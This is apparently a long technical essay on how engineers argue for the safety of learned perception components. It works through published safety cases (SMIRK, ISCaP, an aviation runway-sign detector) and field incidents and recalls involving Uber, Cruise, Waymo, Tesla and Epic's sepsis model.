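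Engineers can rule out some shared causes of failure in the design, before any test. The valet-parking system that Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance describe has an emergency brake that relies on the same learned object detector the car uses to perceive obstacles. If the detector misses a person, the brake does nothing. EASA's guidance, as Torens and colleagues summarise it, calls for engineers to establish that separate protective measures are independent. A checker with its own radar would meet this requirement more easily than one that shares the car's camera, because with a shared camera a strip of tape could disable both the checker and the system it checks.

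#### End-to-end driving models

An end-to-end driving model may not produce a list of pedestrians for a monitor to examine. A physical checker can instead examine the planned path and reject it if it runs through a measured obstacle, leaves the mapped road or needs more grip than the tyres have. The model that Gagvani and colleagues studied generates 50 candidate paths for each scene. A checker could reject those that break a limit and brake the car if none remains.

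An independent check of the driving model's planned path requires measurements that do not come from that model. Some end-to-end models also display the objects they have supposedly detected, but the display comes from the same internal activity as the path and can share its errors. In a camera-only car, the checker needs a second network to estimate distances, and both networks may have learned from the same recordings. Separate range sensors make the check more plausibly independent but require extra equipment.

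Even with good sensors, the checker covers only dangers that can be expressed as distances, speeds and forces. A path through a red light at an empty junction breaks none of these limits. To reject it, the checker would have to recognise the red light, which again means identifying a human category from pixels.

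## Published safety cases for learned components

Every safety case for a learned perception component has to connect a human category, such as "pedestrian", to the output of a trained network. If engineers publish the whole argument, outsiders can find the step that makes this connection and check the numbers on either side of it. Two research teams and an engineer at NASA's Ames Research Center have published arguments detailed enough for this, though none concerns a product in service. A published argument shows how engineers reason but does not establish that their system is safe. Readers may find a gap in it, but they can also miss a hazard that the engineers missed.

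### SMIRK, a complete case for a simulated car

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), Borg, Henriksson and colleagues present a full safety case for SMIRK, a system that brakes for pedestrians when the driver does not. They followed AMLAS and published the software, the data and the argument. SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator, and its developers say nobody should ever use it in a real vehicle.

A radar detects an object ahead. If the car would reach it in less than four seconds, a network looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. If the network finds one, a monitor checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data, and a few hand-written rules check that the result is physically plausible. If both checks pass, the car brakes at full force.

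The operational design domain is deliberately limited to single-lane country roads with clear markings, in dry daylight, at up to 70 km/h. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at constant speed. At 70 km/h the car covers 78 metres in four seconds, which fits the 80-metre range in most of the performance targets.

Borg and colleagues start from the top-level requirement to brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent, and refine it into a requirement on the recognition component and then into numerical targets. In all of these, "pedestrian" has its ordinary meaning, except that it excludes people sitting or lying on the road. The meaning changes in the data requirements, under which the data must cover every type of pedestrian in the operating domain. The team took those types from the simulator's catalogue of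 objects, so "pedestrian" now means eight figures: a man and a woman in each of three styles of dress, a child, and a male construction worker. This list is complete for the simulated world, but for a real road somebody would have to decide which kinds of people to include.

Each figure went through the same 616 scenarios, which varied its speed, direction and distance. The team trained the network on two men and a woman, and ran the final test on a businesswoman, the child and the construction worker, none of whom appeared in the training data. Dividing the data by figure separates training from testing much more strictly than dividing video frames at random.

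The team compared the data with Swedish accident statistics to judge whether it was balanced. People under 20 account for 12% of pedestrian deaths in Sweden, and the child makes up 12.5% of the SMIRK data. But that percentage is for the whole dataset, and the part used for training contains no child.

| Target in the final test | Limit | Detector alone | Detector with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians detected within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
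| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five images with two or more misses | at most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector met the limit on false detections only with the monitor. Pyramids, which stood in for harmless objects, caused about half of the false detections. In most of the others, the network had drawn a badly fitting box around a real child. Braking for these children would have been correct, so a detection scored as false is not always hazardous.

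Publishing the case also lets readers check it for consistency. Under the requirements section, 99% of five-image runs must contain no more than one miss, so at most 1% may fail, but the results section uses a limit of 3%. With the monitor switched on, SMIRK meets the 3% limit but not the 1% limit.

#### The construction worker

The monitor rejected every simple shape in the test, but the number of pedestrians missed within 50 metres rose from 165 to 2,927. The published tables show which pedestrians were missed, because they list results for men, women and children separately and the final test contained only one figure of each.

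| Figure (about 67,600 images each) | Missed by the detector alone | Missed with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Construction worker | 54 | 2,600 |
| Businesswoman | 74 | 87 |
| Child | 4,126 | 4,329 |

Most of the missed children were more than 80 metres away, beyond the range of the requirements. But the construction worker accounts for 92% of the misses the monitor added, all within 50 metres. Since every figure went through the same scenarios, the system must have missed him in roughly 8% to 9% of the close images. The 7% limit applies to all pedestrians together, so the system still passes. Borg and colleagues do not make this comparison. They analyse children as the most difficult group and find that the system meets the requirements for them.

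The detector recognised the worker almost every time, so the mismatch is in the monitor, which often grouped him with the unfamiliar objects even though a person would easily see that he is a pedestrian. His clothes are a likely reason, since the training figures wore casual or business dress, but confirming this would take a further experiment. The label "male" makes the problem easy to overlook because it suggests a result about men in general.

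SMIRK's monitor can only cancel braking, and once it rejects an object, that object stays rejected for the rest of the encounter. The team chose to guard against false braking because a driver can still brake for a pedestrian the system misses, but cannot counteract sudden full braking. This is reasonable for a driver-assistance system. In a driverless car, nobody would be there to brake if the same monitor rejected a pedestrian who looked unlike the training data.

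#### What the braking tests add

Borg and colleagues also tested the complete SMIRK system in 25 pedestrian scenarios, chosen from 2,430 combinations so that every pair of conditions appeared at least once. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25 and avoided 23 collisions. In one of the other two, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, which left almost no time to slow down. SMIRK never braked for a simple shape. It succeeded in all four scenarios with the construction worker, but four successes are too few to rule out a substantial failure rate.

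The team acknowledges several limits of the case. The simulated scenes contain only what someone has scripted, so the network was exposed to very few objects other than pedestrians. All pedestrians had the same radar signature. The monitor was unreliable for objects closer than 10 metres, so the team switched it off at that range. The team has not systematically analysed which parts of the argument would apply to a real vehicle.

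### ISCaP, from a crash rate to missed frames

The SMIRK team took its target of 93% from an example in AMLAS and checked in simulation that it was good enough. In *The missing link* (2021), Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, including Kuwajima and other engineers from Denso, wanted to derive such targets from the acceptable crash rate. They point out that an earlier template for autonomous vehicles has one sample claim about the limit on crashes per million miles and another about the share of images in which a detector finds traffic lights, but no argument connecting the two. Their own template, ISCaP, provides that argument.

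The template starts with a limit on the probability of a crash caused by misperception. Engineers divide this risk budget among driving situations in which a perception error could be dangerous. For each situation, they calculate

crash probability ≤ E × M × C

where E is how often the situation occurs, M is the probability that a dangerous pattern of errors occurs in it, and C is the probability that such a pattern ends in a crash. They then divide M by conditions that affect only perception, such as lighting or crowding, and relate it to the error rate on single frames.

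In the case study, a car approaches a stopped car at up to 40 km/h. A network detects other vehicles from laser measurements ten times a second. Physical analysis and simulation showed that the most dangerous interruption in braking lasts 0.48 seconds, or five frames. The car's tracking software keeps tracking a vehicle until the network has missed it in nine consecutive frames. A crash therefore requires at least 14 missed frames, which gives a safety margin of 1.4 seconds.

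An approach lasts at most 55 frames. If the network misses the stopped car in each frame with probability p, independently of the other frames, the probability of at least 14 misses is

M = Σ (55 choose m) · pᵐ · (1 − p)⁵⁵⁻ᵐ, for m from 14 to 55

Salay and colleagues estimated p from KITTI, a public collection of recorded drives around Karlsruhe.

| | Uncrowded scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
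| Frames with a car ahead | 1,479 | 67 |
| Share in which the network missed it | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Upper bound on that share | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Resulting bound on M | 0.00115% | 0.206% |
| Upper bound on how common such scenes are | 97.3% | 4.3% |

Weighting the two values of M by how common the scenes are gives about one dangerous pattern in 10,000 approaches. Salay and colleagues cautiously assume that every such pattern causes a crash, and that the car meets a stopped vehicle at every junction, with junctions 500 metres apart. This gives an upper bound of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ crashes per frame, or one crash every 5,000 kilometres, which is far too weak to justify putting the car on the road.

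Almost nine-tenths of the bound comes from crowded scenes, which the researchers expected to be harder. The network missed a smaller share of cars in crowded scenes than in the others, but the upper bound for crowded scenes is high because there were only 67 frames to test. Engineers can therefore use the calculation to find where they need more data, but not to find where the network is weakest.

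#### Cars that the network never sees

At the bottom of the template, engineers connect the human category to the model by counting the frames in which a labelled car has no matching detection. The count excludes errors that don't matter in the situation, such as missing a parked car behind the vehicle, so it is more relevant to safety than a general accuracy score.

Extending the miss rate from single frames to whole approaches assumes that misses in different frames are independent. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption suits typical cars but not unusual ones, which the network may miss in every frame. Suppose one stopped car in 1,000 is of a kind that the network never detects. This raises the average miss rate in uncrowded scenes only from 5.2% to about 5.3%, too little to notice in 1,479 frames. But the network misses such a car in all 55 frames of an approach, so these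 cars alone add one dangerous approach in 1,000, ten times the published bound for all cars. The 1.4-second margin protects against brief gaps in detection, but not against missing a vehicle that lies outside the learned category.

Salay and colleagues propose separate formulas for typical and atypical cars. That would correct the calculation, provided engineers can tell which cars are atypical for the network. People might think of a car with a boat on its roof but not of a paint finish that reflects laser light oddly.

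They also see an advantage in keeping the same argument structure when engineers retrain the network. Only the error rates at the bottom change, so updating the safety case takes little work. But a retrained network may have new weaknesses that cut across the old conditions, and the fixed structure would then average over them.

### From an aviation safety objective to a model requirement

In aviation, engineers start from an official limit on how often a failure may occur, which depends on how serious its effects are. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, shows how to derive a requirement on a neural network from such a limit. His example is a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. Pilots also watch for these signs themselves, so a missing warning counts as a minor failure, with a limit of one in 1,000 flight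 hours.

Pai keeps the allocation from an earlier analysis, which used a fault tree to divide the limit among the system's parts. Given the number of signs on an average flight, the learned component may fail to report a sign in at most one taxi operation in 5,000 (2 × 10⁻⁴).

The next step depends on how much time the component has. At the maximum taxiing speed of 30 knots, with three seconds for the pilot to react and braking at 6 m/s², the aircraft needs about 66 metres to stop. The system must detect the sign from 85 metres, which leaves 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds. It decides on the basis of 12 successive images and reports a sign if the network finds it in at least six. It therefore fails if the network misses the sign in seven or more. If q is the probability of a miss in one image and the images are independent, the probability of failure is

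P = Σ (12 choose m) · qᵐ · (1 − q)¹²⁻ᵐ, for m from 7 to 12

P reaches the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ at q ≈ 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at q = 0.1, where P is about 5 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of what the objective allows. By this calculation, a network that overlooks a sign in one image out of ten is good enough for a system that may overlook only one sign in 5,000.

The result is sensitive to the method of calculation. The earlier analysis used a different approximation, allowed a miss rate of 0.19, and required only five detections. Under Pai's formula, those values give about one failure in 2,500, twice the limit.

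Pai then works out how much test data the requirement needs. Engineers want the measured miss rate to differ from the true one by at most ε, except with probability δ. A standard inequality, which holds for any distribution of inputs, gives the number of independent samples as

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Pai sets δ to 0.001 and ε to 0.012, half the difference between 0.1 and 0.124. These values require 26,393 samples, which must be representative of actual use.

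#### Ten per cent of images or ten per cent of signs

This derivation applies the human category to one image at a time, asking whether it shows a "No Entry" sign and whether the network found it. Pai assumes that nothing on the airfield could be mistaken for such a sign and leaves false alarms for later work. He says the requirements are therefore more optimistic than they should be.

Twelve images taken within 1.2 seconds are also far from independent. As in the stop-sign example from AMLAS, an average over images can hide repeated misses of the same signs. A network that misses one sign in ten every time and always detects the others meets the requirement of 0.1, but its rate of unreported signs is 500 times what the objective allows.

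Pai recognises that the images are not independent. He argues that the formula only sets requirements, and that engineers must verify the component on realistic sequences against the full list, including the limit of one failure in 5,000. This keeps the method sound but removes much of its practical benefit. Under the zero-failure rule, engineers need about 15,000 independent approaches to signs without a failure to demonstrate that limit directly, and a large set of separate images cannot replace them.

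### Medicine and companies

Part of the safety argument is easier for the sepsis system that Paterson and colleagues describe than for a pedestrian detector, because the sepsis system's output is a dose. A hospital could follow Adelard's advice to restrict outputs to a safe range, for example by having a simple program block any recommendation that raises a drug's dose by more than a fixed amount in one step. The rule would not catch a dose that is within the limit but wrong for a particular patient. To argue that such errors are rare, engineers would again need evidence about kinds of patients, including kinds that clinicians have no name for.

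Driverless-car companies have also published safety arguments, but a public framework can be much less specific than the research cases. Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks, released a safety case framework in 2021 that covers the whole development process. According to Salay and colleagues, its claims are high-level and never reach individual components. They give "The systems engineering process is appropriate for safety critical design" as typical of its most detailed claims. Outsiders can learn from such a framework which topics the company considers important, but they cannot check the step from "pedestrian" to a network's output because the framework does not include it.

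Liability gives companies a reason to be cautious about publishing safety cases. Borg and colleagues found their industrial partners extremely reluctant to put their names to anything that might imply responsibility for SMIRK, even though it runs only in a simulator. They report that legal discussions can stall such projects completely. They obtained agreement by adding disclaimers and largely removing the record of which partner had contributed what, and they acknowledge that this weakens the study. A company with vehicles on public roads has more to lose, so it may have a detailed safety argument that it has not published.

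### Four questions to ask of each case

The three worked cases differ in what they set out to show, but the same questions apply to each.

| | SMIRK | ISCaP case study | Runway-sign detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who defined the categories? | The project team, from the simulator's catalogue | Safety analysts and the people who labelled KITTI | Safety analysts, for one standard airport sign |
| How did they judge the data adequate? | Coverage of listed conditions; comparison with accident statistics | Allowance for sample size; they assumed the sample was representative | A minimum number of independent, representative samples |
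| What margin did they keep? | Braking from four seconds before impact | 14 missed frames before a crash is possible | A required miss rate of 0.1 where 0.124 would do |
| What could reveal a mismatch in use? | The driver; the monitor, for false detections only | No specific check | The pilot |

In every case, people defined the categories without first examining how the trained network divides its inputs. This matters least for the airport sign, because the authorities set a fixed design for it. Wear, shadows and unusual backgrounds can still produce groups of signs that the network treats differently but people do not.

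SMIRK's four seconds and ISCaP's 14 frames are physical margins, which allow for a late or interrupted detection whatever its cause. The difference between 0.1 and 0.124 is a statistical margin, which covers a somewhat higher miss rate than expected, but only if the misses are scattered as the formula assumes.

None of the arguments has a developed method for finding a mismatch after release. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) outlines one way to use operating experience, by applying conservative Bayesian inference to the record of successes and failures in service. Part of a network's failure probability can never disappear, because people sometimes label the same image differently, and in those cases the human category has no sharp boundary for the network to match.

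Zhao and colleagues consider changes in how people use a system a major challenge for this approach. The method also depends on someone noticing the failures. If SMIRK's monitor rejected a real construction worker and the driver braked in time, there would be no crash to record. Engineers would learn of the miss only if the car saved an image whenever a driver braked hard for something the system had ignored, and someone then checked who was in the image.

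## Accidents, recalls and safety records of systems in use

After an accident, investigators can sometimes obtain the moment-by-moment labels a system gave a person. The most detailed public example is the death of a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. The car was a modified Volvo in which Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was testing its own driving system. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructed the last seconds before the collision from the car's recorded data.

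### Tempe, 2018

A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across a dry, lit road at about 10 p.m., away from any crosswalk, while an Uber test car approached at about 45 mph (72 km/h). These conditions were within the system's operational design domain. Uber allowed tests on mapped routes at up to 45 mph, in most weather and at any time of day. Its test cars had already driven this route about 50,000 times.

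The system sorted objects into vehicles, pedestrians, bicyclists and "other". It predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal that depended on its label. For example, it generally expected a vehicle in a traffic lane to continue along that lane. Whenever the label changed, the system stopped using the earlier positions. It treated "other" objects as stationary. It also assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, but could predict from their movement that they would cross, as long as it kept labelling them as pedestrians.

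| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
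| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The radar detected the woman when she was about 107 metres away, which gave the car enough room to stop. The system limited braking to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s² per second. With those limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. It was 74 metres from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the collision, and about 46 metres away 2.5 seconds before. If the system had predicted her path correctly at either moment, the car could have stopped in time, though barely at the later one.

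#### Labels, rules and people

The unstable label is the part of the accident most likely to involve learned categories. A person pushing a bicycle shares features with both pedestrians and cyclists, and the system never settled on "pedestrian". The NTSB attributes the missing label to her position away from a crosswalk and to a design that did not consider jaywalking, but it does not explain how her position affected the label. Engineers may have written a rule linking the two, or a model may have learned the link from data in which most people crossed at crosswalks.

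The other steps followed rules that engineers had written. When the system gave an object a new label, it erased the object's motion history. Because the engineers worried about false alarms, the system also suppressed braking for one second after it detected an emergency. It then braked as hard as its limits allowed only if this could still prevent the collision. In Tempe, braking could not prevent the collision, so 0.2 seconds before impact the system sounded an alert and began a plan to slow down gradually.

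Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, partly because Uber's and Volvo's radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with its braking system on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed ideal sensors.

The safety driver looked down towards her phone for most of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and its list of contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one the previous autumn.

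Uber's staff already had a word, "jaywalking", for the situation that its software did not allow for. Its drivers told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers, and its training course prepared drivers for them by using motorised dummies to simulate pedestrians. Better knowledge of the network's features might have explained the labels, but the engineers did not need it to discover that the software did not allow for jaywalkers.

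After the crash, Uber made the system keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed, treat jaywalking as a possible goal, and brake without the one-second delay. In Uber's simulation, the new software labelled the woman correctly at 88 metres and braked more than four seconds before the original impact. Several things had changed at once, so the result does not show which mattered most. Keeping the motion history is still a good defence against category mismatch, because it makes a wrong or unstable label less dangerous even if nobody can correct it.

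### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi recognised her correctly and made its serious mistake afterwards. The engineering firm Exponent, which Cruise hired to find the technical cause, determined that the taxi had accurately detected, classified and tracked both the woman and the other car, as Axios reported in *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

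The taxi slowed only slightly before it hit her. According to the insurance magazine Carrier Management (2024), its lidar, a laser sensor, could then detect only her legs. A wheel ran over her before the taxi stopped. The taxi misclassified the frontal collision as a side impact, so it began to pull over instead of staying where it was. According to Fortune (2024), it dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) while she was pinned beneath it.

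Pulling over after a side impact can be sensible, since a stopped car blocks traffic. But the Cruise robotaxi misjudged its position and did not recognise that it was already in the lane next to the kerb, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. Pulling over would therefore have gained little even if nobody had been underneath the car.

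The system misidentified the type of collision, so a test of pedestrian detection would not have revealed the problem. A trained classifier can mistake a frontal collision for a side impact, but so can hand-written rules that receive incomplete tracking data. The word "classified" in press accounts does not establish which of these happened here. Koopman (2024) analysed the event for a safety engineering conference, working from a redacted version of Exponent's analysis.

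The case also shows how much field evidence depends on disclosure. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. According to Cruise, one reason the state gave was that the company had failed to disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after the collision. A record that described only a car hitting a woman and stopping would have omitted the system's most serious error.

### Waymo and the school buses

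American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended. In October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation of Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, titled *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). By late November, the Austin school district had documented 19 violations by Waymo's vehicles, which an NHTSA official raised with the company in an email (Topka's *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025).

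Waymo recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles after some stopped for school buses and then drove on (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). Waymo said it had designed its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, which include school buses. After a software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions, the software in some cars determined that they were blocking the bus they had stopped for. Waymo counted 12 related police citations and no collisions.

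On this account, the cars recognised the bus, but it belonged to two engineered categories with conflicting rules: vehicles to stop for and vehicles to make way for. The priority rule predated August but caused no such behaviour until the prediction method changed. The recall report does not identify what in a bus's appearance or movement led to the different prediction, so learned categories may have contributed. Waymo's remedy was to prevent the rule against obstructing a vehicle from overriding the rule to wait for a school bus.

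Waymo finished installing this update on 17 November 2025, but the violations continued. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus, according to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car's system prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo did.

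In that case the car stopped correctly and referred the question to a person, who gave the wrong answer. Engineers who use a human to check a learned component therefore also have to measure how often the human is wrong, especially when that person views the scene remotely.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a review of 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the remedy had worked, because most of the reported incidents happened after it was applied (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). The agency still has to identify the causes (Engadget, *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*). Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, when fewer school buses run, and a violation leads to a citation only if someone records it.

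### Floods, closed lanes and a hidden police officer

Waymo's other recent recalls vary in how much they reveal about the cause.

| Date of filing | Vehicles | Behaviour | Published explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed but did not stop for flooded lanes on faster roads | None, though the car had detected the water |
| 2 July 2026 | 3,871 | Drove into freeway construction zones at speed | Wrong priorities "and/or" failure to recognise the zone |
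| 19 November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes | Some cars did not correctly recognise the closure |
| 19 November 2026 | 4,488 | Moved off at a junction where an officer had told it to stop | The system did not retain the command once the officer was hidden |

The flood recall followed an incident on 20 April, when an empty car detected potentially impassable water on a 40 mph road and continued at reduced speed (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). The water swept it into a creek in San Antonio, according to WSOC-TV's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026). The car had detected the flood, so the fault lay in how it estimated the depth or how it acted on that estimate. As an interim remedy, Waymo narrowed the operating domain with weather restrictions and map changes. Human terms worked well enough for setting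 these restrictions because forecasts and maps can show where floods are likely, whatever the network detects.

Errors in construction zones were harder to fix. Waymo's July recall covered 13 events in Phoenix and the San Francisco area (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026). In seven of them, all on 18 May, cars drove between the cones that closed a lane. By the end of June, Waymo had updated its software to recognize these zones better, give them more weight against other hazards, and reduce speed in them. Eight more cars entered closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more did so on 9 November, after Waymo imposed further restrictions (Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*).

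California then barred Waymo from its freeways, and the company stopped freeway service nationwide. It reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events (The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*). The recurrence suggests that the first fix missed some arrangements of cones and vehicles that people would call a closed lane. But the software could have behaved the same way even if it recognised every closed lane, because it still gave too much weight to other hazards. The phrase "and/or" in the July filing leaves that possibility open.

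In May 2026 a Waymo car correctly stopped at an officer's signal. Passing traffic then blocked its view of the officer, and the car moved forward and collided with another vehicle. As in the Tempe crash, the system lost information it had already obtained. A test of how well the car recognises hand signals in single images would not have found this fault.

### Tesla

In early 2022 Tesla recalled 53,822 cars because their software could let them roll through junctions with stop signs on every side at up to 5.6 mph. The error came entirely from a "rolling stop" feature that engineers had written deliberately, so it is not evidence about the network's categories.

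An investigation that NHTSA opened in October 2024 is more relevant to mismatched categories. It covered about 2.4 million Teslas and followed four reported crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. The agency set out to examine whether the driving system could detect reduced visibility and respond appropriately. People group glare, fog and dust together because all three make it hard to see, but a network may fail at a different point in each. The decision to investigate did not establish what caused the crashes.

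### A sepsis alarm in a hospital

Medical systems can also perform much worse in use than in development. Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, sold hospitals a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

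Researchers in Michigan measured how often Epic's sepsis model gives a higher score to a patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported values between 0.76 and 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63. At the alarm threshold they examined, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis, or 67%. It raised alarms in 6,971 hospital stays, only about one in eight of which involved sepsis.

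A clinician who relied on the development results would have expected much more from these alarms. But the comparison does not show that the model used strange features, because the patients may have differed from those in Epic's data, or the two evaluations may have used different definitions of sepsis onset. A model can also learn from signs that doctors already suspect an infection, such as test orders, and these signs depend on a hospital's habits. Epic's model was proprietary, so outsiders could measure its errors more easily than they could explain them.

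### Crash rates of driverless fleets

Recalls describe failures but don't show how often human drivers would have done worse. When it announced the school-bus recall in December 2025, Waymo claimed that its cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers (Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025), or about 92% fewer. The company also claimed 80% fewer crashes with any injury and 91% fewer with serious injuries, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*.

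In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), most of them Waymo employees, compared the crash rates of Waymo vehicles and human drivers. They used miles driven without a safety driver up to January 2025 and human crash records from the areas where Waymo operated, excluding freeways. Waymo vehicles had 96% fewer injury crashes per mile with other vehicles at intersections than the human benchmark (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%).

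Even a small number of crashes can support such a result. Suppose that human drivers would have had 36 pedestrian injury crashes over the same distance and the fleet had three. Allowing for chance, a count of three is consistent with a long-run average of anywhere from about 0.6 to 8.8, so the reduction would be between 76% and 98%. But 56.7 million miles is too short a distance to compare deaths, because human drivers would have had only about 0.6 fatal crashes over it at the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used.

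There are several objections to these comparisons:

- The human average includes drunk and exhausted drivers, and old cars without emergency braking. A sober, attentive driver in a new car would be harder to beat.
- People often do not report minor crashes to the police, so researchers have to estimate the missing ones. The choice of estimate affects the result, though less for serious crashes.
- Waymo chooses where and when its cars drive. The restrictions after the flood recall, for example, keep its cars off some roads when the risk is highest.
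- The total combines many software versions. The school-bus defect that Waymo described affected only releases from August to November 2025, and miles driven before then say little about it.

These objections make the exact percentages uncertain, but they are unlikely to explain a twelvefold difference on their own. Waymo's cars have more likely than not injured fewer people per mile than average human drivers would have on the same streets. The evidence applies to Waymo's vehicles and operating conditions, not to other companies' systems.

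### How a good average and a strange failure fit together

None of the school-bus violations described in the first recall caused a collision, and neither did any of the 11 closed-lane events in October and November 2026, so crash rates do not include them. In May, Waymo said it was providing over half a million trips a week. At that rate it would have made about 2.9 million trips between 1 October and 9 November, with one closed-lane event for about every 260,000 trips. Even if one of those events had injured somebody, Waymo's overall record would hardly have changed.

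For a road worker behind the cones, the relevant figure is how often a car that meets a closed lane enters it. If the cars met 200 such lanes in those weeks, for example, they entered 5.5% of them, an unacceptable rate. The public filings do not give the number of encounters, so outsiders cannot calculate the real rate. Failures in rare road situations barely change the overall average, as with failures on rare groups of pedestrians in a test set.

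A fleet's failures can also cluster because every car runs the same or similar software. If an arrangement of cones misleads one car, it is likely to mislead the next, as the seven events on 18 May suggest. Human drivers also make the same mistake in succession, as the vehicles passing the Austin school bus did. But a software update can introduce or remove an error in every city where the fleet operates.

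Not every collision reveals an unusual failure. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica hit a child who had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV. The child reported minor injuries, and NHTSA and the NTSB opened investigations. A human driver would also have had trouble seeing the child in time, so the collision alone is not evidence of a category mismatch.

### Why the cause usually stays hidden

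US recall reports contain a field called "Description of the cause". Waymo left it blank in its reports on recalls involving school buses, floods and construction zones, although it partly explained the school bus and construction zone problems elsewhere in the form. Those explanations cover what the car recognised, predicted or prioritised, but not the internal features behind those decisions. NHTSA can accept a remedy without that information.

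Even the unusually detailed record from Tempe doesn't show which patterns in the laser data caused the system to change its label from "vehicle" to "other" to "bicycle". A company that keeps its sensor recordings could investigate this by replaying an incident with one thing altered, such as the bicycle or the spacing of the cones, and checking whether the output changes. Outsiders cannot do this without the recordings and the software version that was running.

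Field records also contain little about mismatches that have not yet caused trouble, such as a detector's reliance on bags. To find them, engineers would have to examine successful trips as well as accidents. Companies can do this with their own data, but regulators rarely ask them to publish the results.
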